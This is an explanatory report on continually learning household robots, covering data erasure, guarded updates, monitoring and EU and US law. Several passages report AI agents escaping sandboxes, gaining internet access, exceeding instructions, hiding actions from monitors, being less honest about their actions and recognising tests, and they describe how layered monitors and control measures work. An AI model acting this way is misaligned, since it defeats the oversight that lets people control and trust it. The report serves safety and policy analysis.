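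The rules on collecting data are even harder to reconcile with open-ended learning. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026) brings together earlier guidance that companies should collect only what a stated purpose requires and delete raw sensor data as soon as they have processed it. Several countries forbid storing data "just in case" it becomes useful. Replay does almost exactly that, keeping old recordings because a later skill might depend on them. A system that chooses its own goals also can't tell a visitor in advance what it will use a recording for.

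EU governments want to relax some of these rules. Their October 2026 position would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. It also drops the European Commission's proposed unconditional right to object, so companies could sometimes continue despite an objection. Sardeli told Soares that this would reduce people's control over their data. On a more favourable reading, the change only writes down what the Data Protection Board had already accepted in principle, although one concern raised on European Law Blog is that legislators would be deciding part of the case-by-case test in advance. The position isn't law yet, and negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

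Courts may act sooner. Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to stop sales of Meta's glasses and bar the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is due by 24 December 2026.

### Why deleting a recording leaves the weights unchanged

Suppose a visitor asks the family to delete yesterday's recording and they do so. The robot trained on it overnight, so its weights still reflect it. For a very simple model, this is easy to put right. If the model stores only the average of 100 measurements, say 20, and someone withdraws a measurement of 30, the new average is

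$$\frac{100 \times 20 - 30}{99} \approx 19.9 .$$

A neural network doesn't allow such a subtraction. Each update depends on the weights that all earlier updates produced:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t, x_t) ,$$

where $x_t$ is the data at step $t$, $g$ the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. Removing the fifth recording would change the weights after step 5, and therefore every gradient after that.

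The dependable way to remove a recording's influence is to restore a copy of the weights from before the recording and repeat all later training without it. At the $138 a day estimated earlier for a large model, removing a recording from 200 days ago would cost about $27,600. To be able to honour one person's request, the maker would also need to have kept every other recording from those 200 days, which means storing far more footage of other people.

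Faster methods adjust the weights so that the model no longer reproduces the unwanted information, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. The experiment with invented facts showed that a model can keep traces of a fact even when it can no longer answer questions about it. Similarly, a robot that fails to name a visitor may still hold information about the visitor's face.

The European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so a request for erasure may extend to the weights. Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete entire models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures, as well as the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. If a robot had only one set of weights,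 deleting them to remove a visitor's data would also remove what it had learned about household objects such as the cupboard and the kettle.

Separate modules would make removal more practical. The robot could store what it learns during a visit in a small added module, like those used to prevent forgetting, and delete the module on request. This would leave the rest of its knowledge unaffected only if the robot had never trained the shared weights on data from that visit.

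## Testing, monitoring and limiting a system that keeps changing

Even if the robot learned only from trustworthy data, its makers wouldn't know in advance how the next round of training would change its behaviour. A test before release applies only to the version tested, and each later update makes the result weaker evidence about the robot's current behaviour.

Tests can miss problems even in a model that doesn't learn after release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first let some of its own staff use. The existing tests suited shorter tasks and hadn't revealed how persistent the model would be. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a barrier in their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but the new model often kept trying. In one case it was told to post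 its results only to the company's Slack, but after an hour it found a way out of the sandbox and published them on a public website. In a household robot that trains every night, the weights would also change between testing and use.

### How small risks add up

Assume that each nightly update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a harmful change that nobody notices, and that the updates are independent. The chance of at least one such change in $n$ updates is

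$$1-(1-0.001)^n ,$$

which is about 31% for 365 updates. A check that catches nine in ten of these changes lowers the chance per update to 0.01% and the chance over the year to about 3.6%.

| Updates in a year | No check | Check catches 9 in 10 | Check catches 99 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly) | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| 365 (nightly) | 31% | 3.6% | 0.36% |
| 1,752 (every five hours) | 83% | 16% | 1.7% |

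The 0.1% is an assumption, and real updates are unlikely to be independent. Harmful changes may cluster, for example if the robot trains on strange scenes for two weeks while builders renovate the kitchen. If they always came in runs of ten, with the same average frequency, the chance of having any in a year would fall below 4%, but a year with any would have ten. Updates may also drift gradually, so that no single one is harmful but after a year the robot is pulling doors twice as hard as it should.

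The check can also fail systematically. Two independent checks that each miss one harmful change in ten would together miss one in a hundred. But if both miss the same changes because neither includes a test in the dark, the second catches nothing that the first missed. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If the robot trains on the same bad data every night, and the check has an independent 10% chance of missing the fault each time, a faulty version has a 52% chance of getting through within a week.

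Measuring a low failure rate takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot breaks something in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a breakage, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. At a minute per attempt, that takes 50 hours. A robot that updates every night will have changed twice before the test ends, so its makers have to update less often, test on several robots at once or accept weaker evidence.

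### A guarded update

A safer procedure separates learning from the use of what the robot has learned:

1. The robot keeps working with its approved weights while a copy of the network trains on the day's recordings.
2. The copy takes a fixed set of tests, which allows comparison over time, and some fresh ones that have never been in its training data.
3. A program compares the results with those of the last approved version and rejects the copy if it does clearly worse on any safety test.
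4. A few robots receive the new weights.
5. People and monitoring programs watch those robots for an agreed period.
6. If something goes wrong, the robots return to the approved weights, and the failure becomes a new test.

OpenAI went through much of this sequence with its persistent model, although its engineers retrained the model, which wasn't learning on its own. They paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that can stop a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is encouraging, but it's the company's own account, and a replay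 doesn't always lead the model to repeat the same action.

The comparison in step 3 can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The newer model was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to keep the base model and train it further, so rejecting a version doesn't have to mean discarding the base model too.

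Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If a new version is allowed to score up to one percentage point lower on a safety test than the last approved version, 20 approvals could lower the score by 20 points without any rejections. The program should therefore also compare each version with the first one that people approved.

Releasing an update to a few robots first helps only if the trial is large enough. If a fault appears once in 1,000 robot-days, 20 robots running for a week have a 13% chance of revealing it, while 100 robots running for a month have a 95% chance. The robots also have to have the same weights. A robot that has learned one family's flat has weights that no other robot has, so its maker would have to limit the trial in other ways, such as to certain rooms or to hours when someone is at home.

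Rolling back restores the robot's earlier weights but can't undo what it did with the faulty ones. When OpenAI's model published its results, the company quickly closed the posting, but other people had already used the method in their own work. This caused no harm, but a broken plate or a leaked recording would be just as irreversible. A faulty version may also have graded attempts or generated data for later versions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's later guidelines therefore ask developers to track every such use. For the robot, rollback would also have to cover any notes the faulty version wrote.

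### Speed, cost and autonomy

The main drawback of a guarded update is delay. If the tests take a day and the trial takes a week, what the robot learns about the cupboard on Monday won't reach its approved weights until the middle of the following week. The copy also can't learn from its own mistakes until the trial begins, because the approved version makes all the movements before then. Practice in a simulator or a test room could give the copy some of this experience, and the maker could let the robot make small adjustments immediately, such as to its grip, within fixed limits.

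Monitoring takes computing power too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing the company uses to run the monitored models. A similar share would add about $9 a day to the $46 estimated earlier for running a large model on the robot's camera images.

Learning can remain largely autonomous under these conditions, because the robot still chooses its data, its exercises and the order in which it practises them. People partly decide what counts as success, because they write the tests that an update must pass. They decide much more if they inspect each lesson and pick the ones to keep, or if they train the robot on its test failures. OpenAI trained on behaviour that its tests had exposed, and found that improvement on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. But a test gives less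 independent evidence once a system has trained to pass it, which is why step 2 needs fresh tests.

### Limits on exploration

A robot can break things while it is still collecting the data for an update, so its makers also need to limit what it tries. Sheth and colleagues propose restricting exploration to a small distance from behaviour already known to be safe. If the robot has safely pulled the cupboard door with a force of 20 newtons, it might be free to try 22. But if every success extends the safe range by 2 newtons, it could be pulling with 40 after ten successes.

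A more careful rule takes uncertainty into account. Let $\mu(a)$ be the load on the hinge that the robot predicts for an action $a$, $\sigma(a)$ the typical error of that prediction, and $L$ the highest load allowed. The robot may try the action only if

$$\mu(a) + 2\sigma(a) \le L .$$

The robot may pull only if the predicted load plus twice the typical error stays within a limit of 60 newtons. A gentle pull with a predicted load of 35 and an error of 5 totals 45, so it is allowed. A harder pull with a predicted load of 48 and an error of 10 totals 68, so the robot must wait. If more gentle pulls reduce the error to 4, the total drops to 56 and the robot can make the harder pull. This lets the robot try harder pulls as its predictions improve, but the rule protects the hinge only if the robot estimates its errors correctly.

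A shield is a separate program that checks each action just before it reaches the motors and blocks or replaces dangerous ones. For example, it could stop the arm whenever a person comes within half a metre. If the shield doesn't learn, it works the same way however much the robot's weights have changed, but it covers only the dangers that its designers thought of and that the sensors can detect. A shield that looks at single actions can also miss harmful combinations. For example, turning on the hob and leaving the kitchen are each normal, but together they can start a fire. OpenAI found the same weakness in software when its model got past a control that examined steps one at a time, and the company now monitors whole sequences.

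Developers can also include safety in the training objective. If $J_r$ is the average reward, $J_c$ the average harm and $d$ the most harm they will accept, the program maximises

$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - d)$$

and raises $\lambda$ for as long as the harm exceeds $d$. With a limit of one breakage per 100 hours, a robot that breaks three things in that time faces a growing penalty until it becomes more careful. The limit applies to an average, so the robot may still break something, and the formula doesn't distinguish a cup from an heirloom unless people give them different costs.

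Borong Zhang, Yaodong Yang and colleagues used this approach in *SafeVLA* (2025) for simulated household robots that find and fetch objects. It reduced a cumulative measure of safety violations by 83.6% compared with the best earlier method, and task success rose slightly. But the training deliberately sought out situations where the robot behaved unsafely, which is harmless in a simulator but would cause damage in a real home. The result therefore supports practising in simulation first more than exploring freely at home.

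The physical robots described earlier relied mainly on people for safety. In the fleet of Wang and colleagues, for example, operators could take over at any time. The fleet's average task score can't replace a violation rate, because a robot may finish restocking a shelf and still bump into someone on the way. Counts of collisions and breakages during months of learning would be much better evidence of safety.

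### Oversight that changes with the system

Sheth and colleagues also want the oversight itself to adapt. They present their proposals as research directions, without experiments, but developers have since used one in a different setting.

That proposal is layered oversight, in which a program that uses little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to programs that use more. Suppose the robot takes an action every five seconds, or 17,280 a day, and two of them are harmful. A first monitor that flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones raises about 175 alerts a day. If a slower program then keeps 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, a person has about 10 to review. This makes the person's job manageable, but the two layers together miss about one harmful action in ten.

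OpenAI uses a system of this kind for its most capable models. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators then examine what it did and, where available, its reasoning. If an alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Layered oversight has therefore been tried in practice, though on software agents rather than robots.

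There is less evidence for overseers that learn alongside the system. They are useful because a fixed overseer will eventually meet behaviour it can't judge, but they can drift too. If the robot and its overseer both train on images of a cupboard held shut by a chair, both may come to accept this as a closed door. Training the overseer on separate data, and testing it regularly on cases that people have judged, would reduce this risk. The closest practical example is OpenAI's use of teams of agents to attack its own sandboxes. The agents found real flaws, but testing a barrier is easier than judging a learner whose behaviour keeps changing.

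Sheth and colleagues also suggest budgets that limit how new or complex each output may be compared with the last. A budget matched to the inspectors' pace would prevent the backlog described earlier, but someone has to choose the unit. Counting changed weights would be a poor measure, because a tiny edit can have a large effect, as GPT-6 Astra's changes to a small model showed. Counting behaviours is a better measure, although one new way of handling knives may deserve more attention than seven new ways of folding towels. Sheth and colleagues would allow more freedom in art or games than in robotics, which seems sensible whatever the unit.

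Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing System M, the controller in their proposed architecture, and letting people intervene in it or constrain it. They give the suggestion only one sentence, and nobody can test it until someone builds the architecture. Still, M would be a convenient place for an audit, because a log of its few summary signals could be short enough to read. People could also constrain M, for example by forbidding it to start physical practice while anyone is asleep. But the log would record only that a robot had practised opening a cupboard for an hour, not that it now pulled too hard.

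The same researchers propose unit tests for each part of the learner and integration tests for the whole. They designed these tests to measure learning ability, but safety also needs to be tested at both levels. A robot with a vision network that recognises plates perfectly and an arm that grips them perfectly can still be dangerous if its controller rewards dropping them.

### The training pauses of 2026

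OpenAI's pauses in research and training in 2026 provide some of the most direct evidence on learning with live connections, although the models worked with code and software tools rather than camera images. During an evaluation in July, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed work to restart case by case. In August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Before July, its monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools.

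The new restrictions failed within weeks. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. The company acknowledged in a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that agents in these tests escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

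Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. In an earlier pilot review, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

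These incidents are strong evidence that testing at release comes too late for some risks, because the models caused trouble while OpenAI was still training and evaluating them. They are much weaker evidence about drift, since a model can break out of a sandbox without any change in its goals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the responsible course for now is to train frontier models with no live internet access.

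A robot that learns from its sensors can't follow this advice completely, because its live input is its training data. But it could learn on board with the internet switched off, since a camera brings images in without sending anything out. It could then share experience with other robots only through a channel that its maker controls.

A home robot's arms would still connect it to the outside world, and they can do damage faster than OpenAI's safeguards respond. The company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. The robot in the earlier example drops a plate every five seconds, so it would break seven in that time. Staff have half an hour to assess an alert, and all 40 plates would be broken well before then. A home robot would need an onboard stop mechanism that works in a fraction of a second.

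### Safety cases for training

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deploying AI systems to developing them, including training and fine-tuning.

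Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run. The managers responsible for the run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, IT之家 reports. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep records of agents' activity that the agents can't alter, and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. Tracking this matters for guarded updates too, because a system that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass every comparison and still be dangerous in use.

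OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Mowshowitz isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would put developers far ahead of where they are now. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release.

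The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning only during development, but the household robot keeps training after deployment. Its maker would therefore need a safety case for a procedure rather than for a particular version of the robot. The maker might argue that the force limit holds whatever the weights become, that no update controls the arms before passing its tests, and that an earlier version can always be restored. The maker would also have to state when the argument no longer applies, for instance when the robot learns to open a cupboard full of glass that no tester had considered.

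## Law and responsibility for systems that learn after release

Product law mostly works by requiring each version of a product to be checked before it is sold. A manufacturer tests a kettle, declares that it meets the rules and sells identical copies. If the company later changes the heating element, it checks the new version. A household robot that trains every night is a new version each morning, and after a year no two homes have the same one. Lawmakers and courts have to decide when learning has turned the robot into a new product, and who is responsible for behavior it learned in a home where the manufacturer never tested it.

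### What the EU AI Act says about learning

Under the first definition in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because adaptiveness is optional, frozen models count as AI systems too, so learning after release doesn't by itself bring a product under the Act or exempt it.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (the company that puts its name on the system) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself.

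A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

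Suppose a hiring tool retrains every month on the past year's applications. Its provider has documented this and promised that the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women will stay below 3 percentage points. A rise in the gap from 1 point to 2 is covered, but a gap of 6 points is outside the range the provider assessed. If the personnel department starts using the tool to choose staff for promotion, the tool's purpose has changed, whether or not its weights have.

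*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CERRE with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, also interprets the exception as covering continuous learning within preset limits. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose between a broad first assessment, which costs more but leaves room for later changes, and a cheaper, narrow one that soon stops covering the system's changes.

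Neither choice suits open-ended learning well. A robot's maker can set a maximum force or a list of forbidden rooms in advance, but it can't list the skills the robot will learn. The exception works only if regulators accept limits on what may change instead of a description of each change. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, so providers had little official help in deciding which changes count as substantial.

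Article 15 sets a separate duty for high-risk systems that keep learning. Developers must do what they can to prevent any biased outputs from shaping the data the system learns from next, and must deal with any such feedback loops that remain. The robot that served more and more tea because it trained on what people drank is a harmless example. A similar loop could do serious harm in a hiring tool that favours graduates of one college and then learns from the people the company hired.

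The duty covers only drift caused by biased outputs feeding back into the system's data. It doesn't cover a robot that grows rougher because it practises on heavy doors. The general requirement that high-risk systems perform consistently throughout their lifecycle might cover that case, but "consistently" fits poorly with a system that people bought because it improves. The sensible reading is that its performance mustn't get worse. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in this article of the Act more generally.

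### Changes that nobody decided to make

The Act assigns responsibility according to who made a change. A customer or another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, becomes that system's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

CERRE writes that the rule on changed purposes is "not well-suited" to systems that take on new uses by themselves, because it depends on a deliberate choice. Its example is a general assistant with tools and planning abilities that starts to take part in selecting job candidates, although nobody deployed it for that. A household robot that sets its own exercises would raise the same difficulty repeatedly. Its owner can't easily be held responsible instead, because the Act's definition of a deployer, the person or body using a system, excludes personal, non-professional use.

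Risks can also arise from the way systems interact. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital has one program that estimates the risk of an operation, a second that uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third that uses it to set alarm levels on the ward. The first program's maker recalibrates it on more recent patients, as the maker's declared plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But the makers of the other two programs tested them with scores on a slightly different scale, so the alarms may now come too late. The hospital has become riskier even though no program has undergone a substantial modification. A home with a learning robot, a learning thermostat and a learning door lock could have the same problem, with nobody responsible for checking how they work together.

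### Which rules a home robot would face, and when

Most of these articles might never apply directly to the robot. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved machinery to a list of products that follow their own safety law. The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of applying Articles 15 and 43 to machines.

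| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Revised product liability rules | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | January 2027 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The added requirements must reflect the Act's demands on high-risk systems, including the duty on feedback loops. But the Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 43, so its exception for learning determined in advance may not apply to machines, which are covered by a separate definition of substantial modification.

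The Machinery Regulation already covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. A robot that learns to grip better can meet these requirements, but one that chooses its own goals can meet them only if "household chores" counts as a defined task, which seems too broad a reading.

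A home robot might not count as machinery, because the regulation excludes some household appliances. If it fell under a different product law, such as the one for radio equipment, and counted as high-risk there, Articles 15 and 43 would apply to it from August 2028. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu criticise this dependence on older product laws in general, arguing that the resulting classification doesn't properly consider the risks specific to AI.

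Under a further concession, a company that sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether learning can be such a change. If "design" means only the learning program, a system could learn for ten years and keep its exemption. If it also includes the weights, a few months of training might end the exemption. The narrower reading is easier to apply, but including the weights fits the purpose of the law better.

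### When updating a general-purpose model creates a new provider

The robot's maker might start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties as a provider are then limited to the modification.

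A developer that trains a model with 30 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens uses about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, at six operations per weight per token, so the threshold is a third of that, or about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$. One robot that learns from one image a second, using each image once, performs about $4 \times 10^{18}$ training operations a day and would take 248 years to reach the threshold. If 10,000 robots sent their experience to one shared model, it would reach the threshold in nine days, assuming that successive updates count cumulatively.

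A threshold of a third of the original training compute is easy to check but is a poor measure of changed behaviour. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and this used a tiny fraction of the threshold amount.

The guidelines treat the original developer differently. Its own further training after the main run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. A developer could therefore update its model every five hours for years and still legally have one model. It would have to keep its documentation up to date but wouldn't start again as a new provider. This avoids thousands of pointless filings, and it means that the amount of change alone never triggers a new review.

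### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving changes in advance. Under its current AI guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for later updates in its original application for a device. The plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again for each one.

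The plan's methods section is the most demanding. Under the December 2024 version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, it covers how the company manages data, retrains the model, evaluates performance and delivers updates. Suppose a program marks suspicious spots on photographs of skin. Its plan might allow retraining on new pictures from the same type of camera, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of cancers in a separate test set for every group of skin tones. A version that finds 93% overall but only 88% on dark skin could not be released. The company would need a new application to extend the program to phone cameras if the plan hadn't mentioned them. A new medical purpose would generally need one too.

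The FDA's final guidance also covers labelling and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Its recommendations aren't binding, but significant changes still legally require authorisation. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA's device centre planned to finish a broader version for all medical devices in 2026.

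A plan can in principle include automatic updates, even ones that differ from one hospital to another, but no authorised device is publicly known to keep changing its own weights in use without a check by its maker. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter that counted 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. A device that altered itself significantly would need either a plan or a new application each time, so 43 is a rough upper limit on how many of the 794 could keep changing themselves in use. Having a plan doesn't mean that a device learns on its own.

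Only 72% of the 43 plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers call the low uptake of plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and say the barriers remain unidentified. Cost could be one barrier, or most makers may not intend to change their devices often enough to need a plan.

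A household robot isn't a medical device, so the FDA's rules wouldn't govern it, but they are an example of how a regulator can approve a learning procedure. This approach would be harder to apply to the robot, because the skin program has one task and a test set with known answers, while the robot's maker would need equally clear tests for thousands of tasks, some of which don't exist yet.

### Who pays when a robot learns a dangerous habit

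Liability rules determine who pays for harm that approval rules did not prevent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires makers to compensate people for injuries and damage to private property caused by a defective product, even if the makers weren't careless.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court must consider, among other circumstances, the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

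Suppose the robot described earlier taught itself over several weeks to hold the cupboard shut by pushing a chair against it, because a closed door in its camera image counted as a success. One night a visitor walks through the dark kitchen, falls over the chair and breaks her wrist. Her losses come to €10,000.

She first has to show that the robot was defective. The maker will answer that people leave chairs in silly places too. That argument could succeed if the robot blocked the path once, but it is much weaker if the robot did so every night, because people can reasonably expect a machine that moves furniture not to create a hazard.

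The maker could also argue that the robot had not learned this behaviour when it left the factory. Normally a manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably arose later. But this defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates keeps that control. A court might also find that the defect was present from the start because the training method rewarded the wrong thing.

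A last defence is that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. The maker's own failure to foresee the defect wouldn't be enough. Researchers have known for years that learning systems exploit badly chosen measures of success, so the defence looks weak for that kind of failure, though it might work for one that nobody had described. EU countries can limit this defence.

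Small changes to the story alter who pays.

| What else happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the robot learned the habit alone | The maker owes the visitor €10,000 |
| The family saw the habit weeks earlier and ignored it | The maker still owes her the full amount; she may also sue the family for negligence, and the maker may try to recover a share from them |
| A rental company had removed the limits on moving furniture without the maker's consent | If this was a substantial modification, the rental company answers as if it were the manufacturer |
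| The owner fell, after praising the robot for the trick | The maker pays less if the owner was partly at fault; at 25% fault, €7,500 |

National negligence law would govern claims against an operator that didn't modify the robot, such as a care service that ran it badly, and claims against the family. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. National rules vary, so the operator's and family's shares of liability are harder to predict than the maker's.

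Proof may be the visitor's biggest problem, because the robot will have trained on hundreds more nights by the time she sues. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it may presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. But the maker can't disclose weights that the robot has overwritten. Saved copies from around the night of the accident would let an expert put the old version in front of the cupboard and see what it does.

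Learning can also extend the time limit for claims, which is normally ten years from when the company first sold the product. Under the directive's recitals, continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, and the modified product counts as newly supplied from the time of the change. A robot sold in 2027 that changed fundamentally in 2033 could therefore expose its maker to claims until 2043. Nobody yet knows how a court would decide when gradual learning had produced a new product.

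### Laws and company rules for frontier models

A few American states regulate the largest AI models, whatever product they are used in. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. At one image a second each, the 10,000 robots that shared one model would take nearly seven years to reach that threshold.

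A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide that a modification is big enough to report. A continual learner would therefore trigger a new report when its own developer judges that it has changed enough. Other duties don't depend on a release. Developers must report critical safety incidents whenever they occur, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

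New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Both laws address catastrophes, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An accident such as a robot tripping a visitor is far outside their scope.

Companies' own frameworks have come closer to measuring continuing change. From 2024, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up, even without a new model. The 2026 rewrite relies instead on risk reports at regular intervals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but somebody has to test a small update properly to find out that its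 effect is large. A fixed interval doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but a system that learns nightly can change a great deal in six months.

### Closing the gaps, and what it would cost

Reassessing a robot after every update would be prohibitively expensive. If an assessment cost €20,000, nightly checks would cost €7.3 million a year for one shared model and €73 billion for 10,000 robots with separate weights. Any workable rule must instead require approval of the learning method, followed by monitoring for signs that the learning has gone outside its limits.

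One option is to extend change control plans to consumer robots. The maker would commit to maximum forces, forbidden actions and tests that every update must pass, and would need new approval only for changes outside those limits. However, limits wide enough for open-ended learning may provide very little assurance. A plan that allows "any safe household task", for example, still leaves open the difficult question of which tasks are safe. Plans would be more convincing if they fixed what must never change, such as the stopping distance from a person, and left the rest open.

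CERRE suggests that regulators publish criteria and worked examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, with numerical thresholds where possible. Publishing these would be inexpensive and would help ordinary providers a lot. For continual learners, the thresholds would have to follow the same principles as the technical checks described earlier. They would have to apply to the total change since the first approved version, measured partly on tests the maker hasn't seen.

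The law could address the problem of proof by requiring makers to keep old versions. A copy of a model with 30 billion weights takes 60 gigabytes, so a year of nightly copies takes about 22 terabytes per robot. If the robot learned only in an added module with 0.8% as many weights, the total would drop to about 175 gigabytes, which is affordable. But the copies might contain traces of personal data that a visitor has asked the family to erase, so the rule would need a time limit and restrictions on access.

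Critics of stricter rules also reasonably point to lost benefits. Suppose an update would cut breakages in each home from ten a month to six, and a review delays it by three months. At €5 per broken item, the delay costs each household €60. If the update has a 1% chance of injuring someone in a given home, at a cost of €5,000, and the review would certainly catch the fault, the review saves each household €50 on average. On these invented figures the review isn't worth the delay, but at a 2% chance of injury it would be. Minor updates may therefore need only automatic tests, while a robot about to start using knives should get a slower review.

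Strict liability may not deter makers from building learning robots. If one robot in 1,000 caused a €10,000 injury each year, compensation would average €10 per robot per year. Makers could insure against that fairly easily once they had accident records. Early on, without those records, an insurer covering 10,000 robots that all learn differently might charge far more or ask the maker to switch the learning off.
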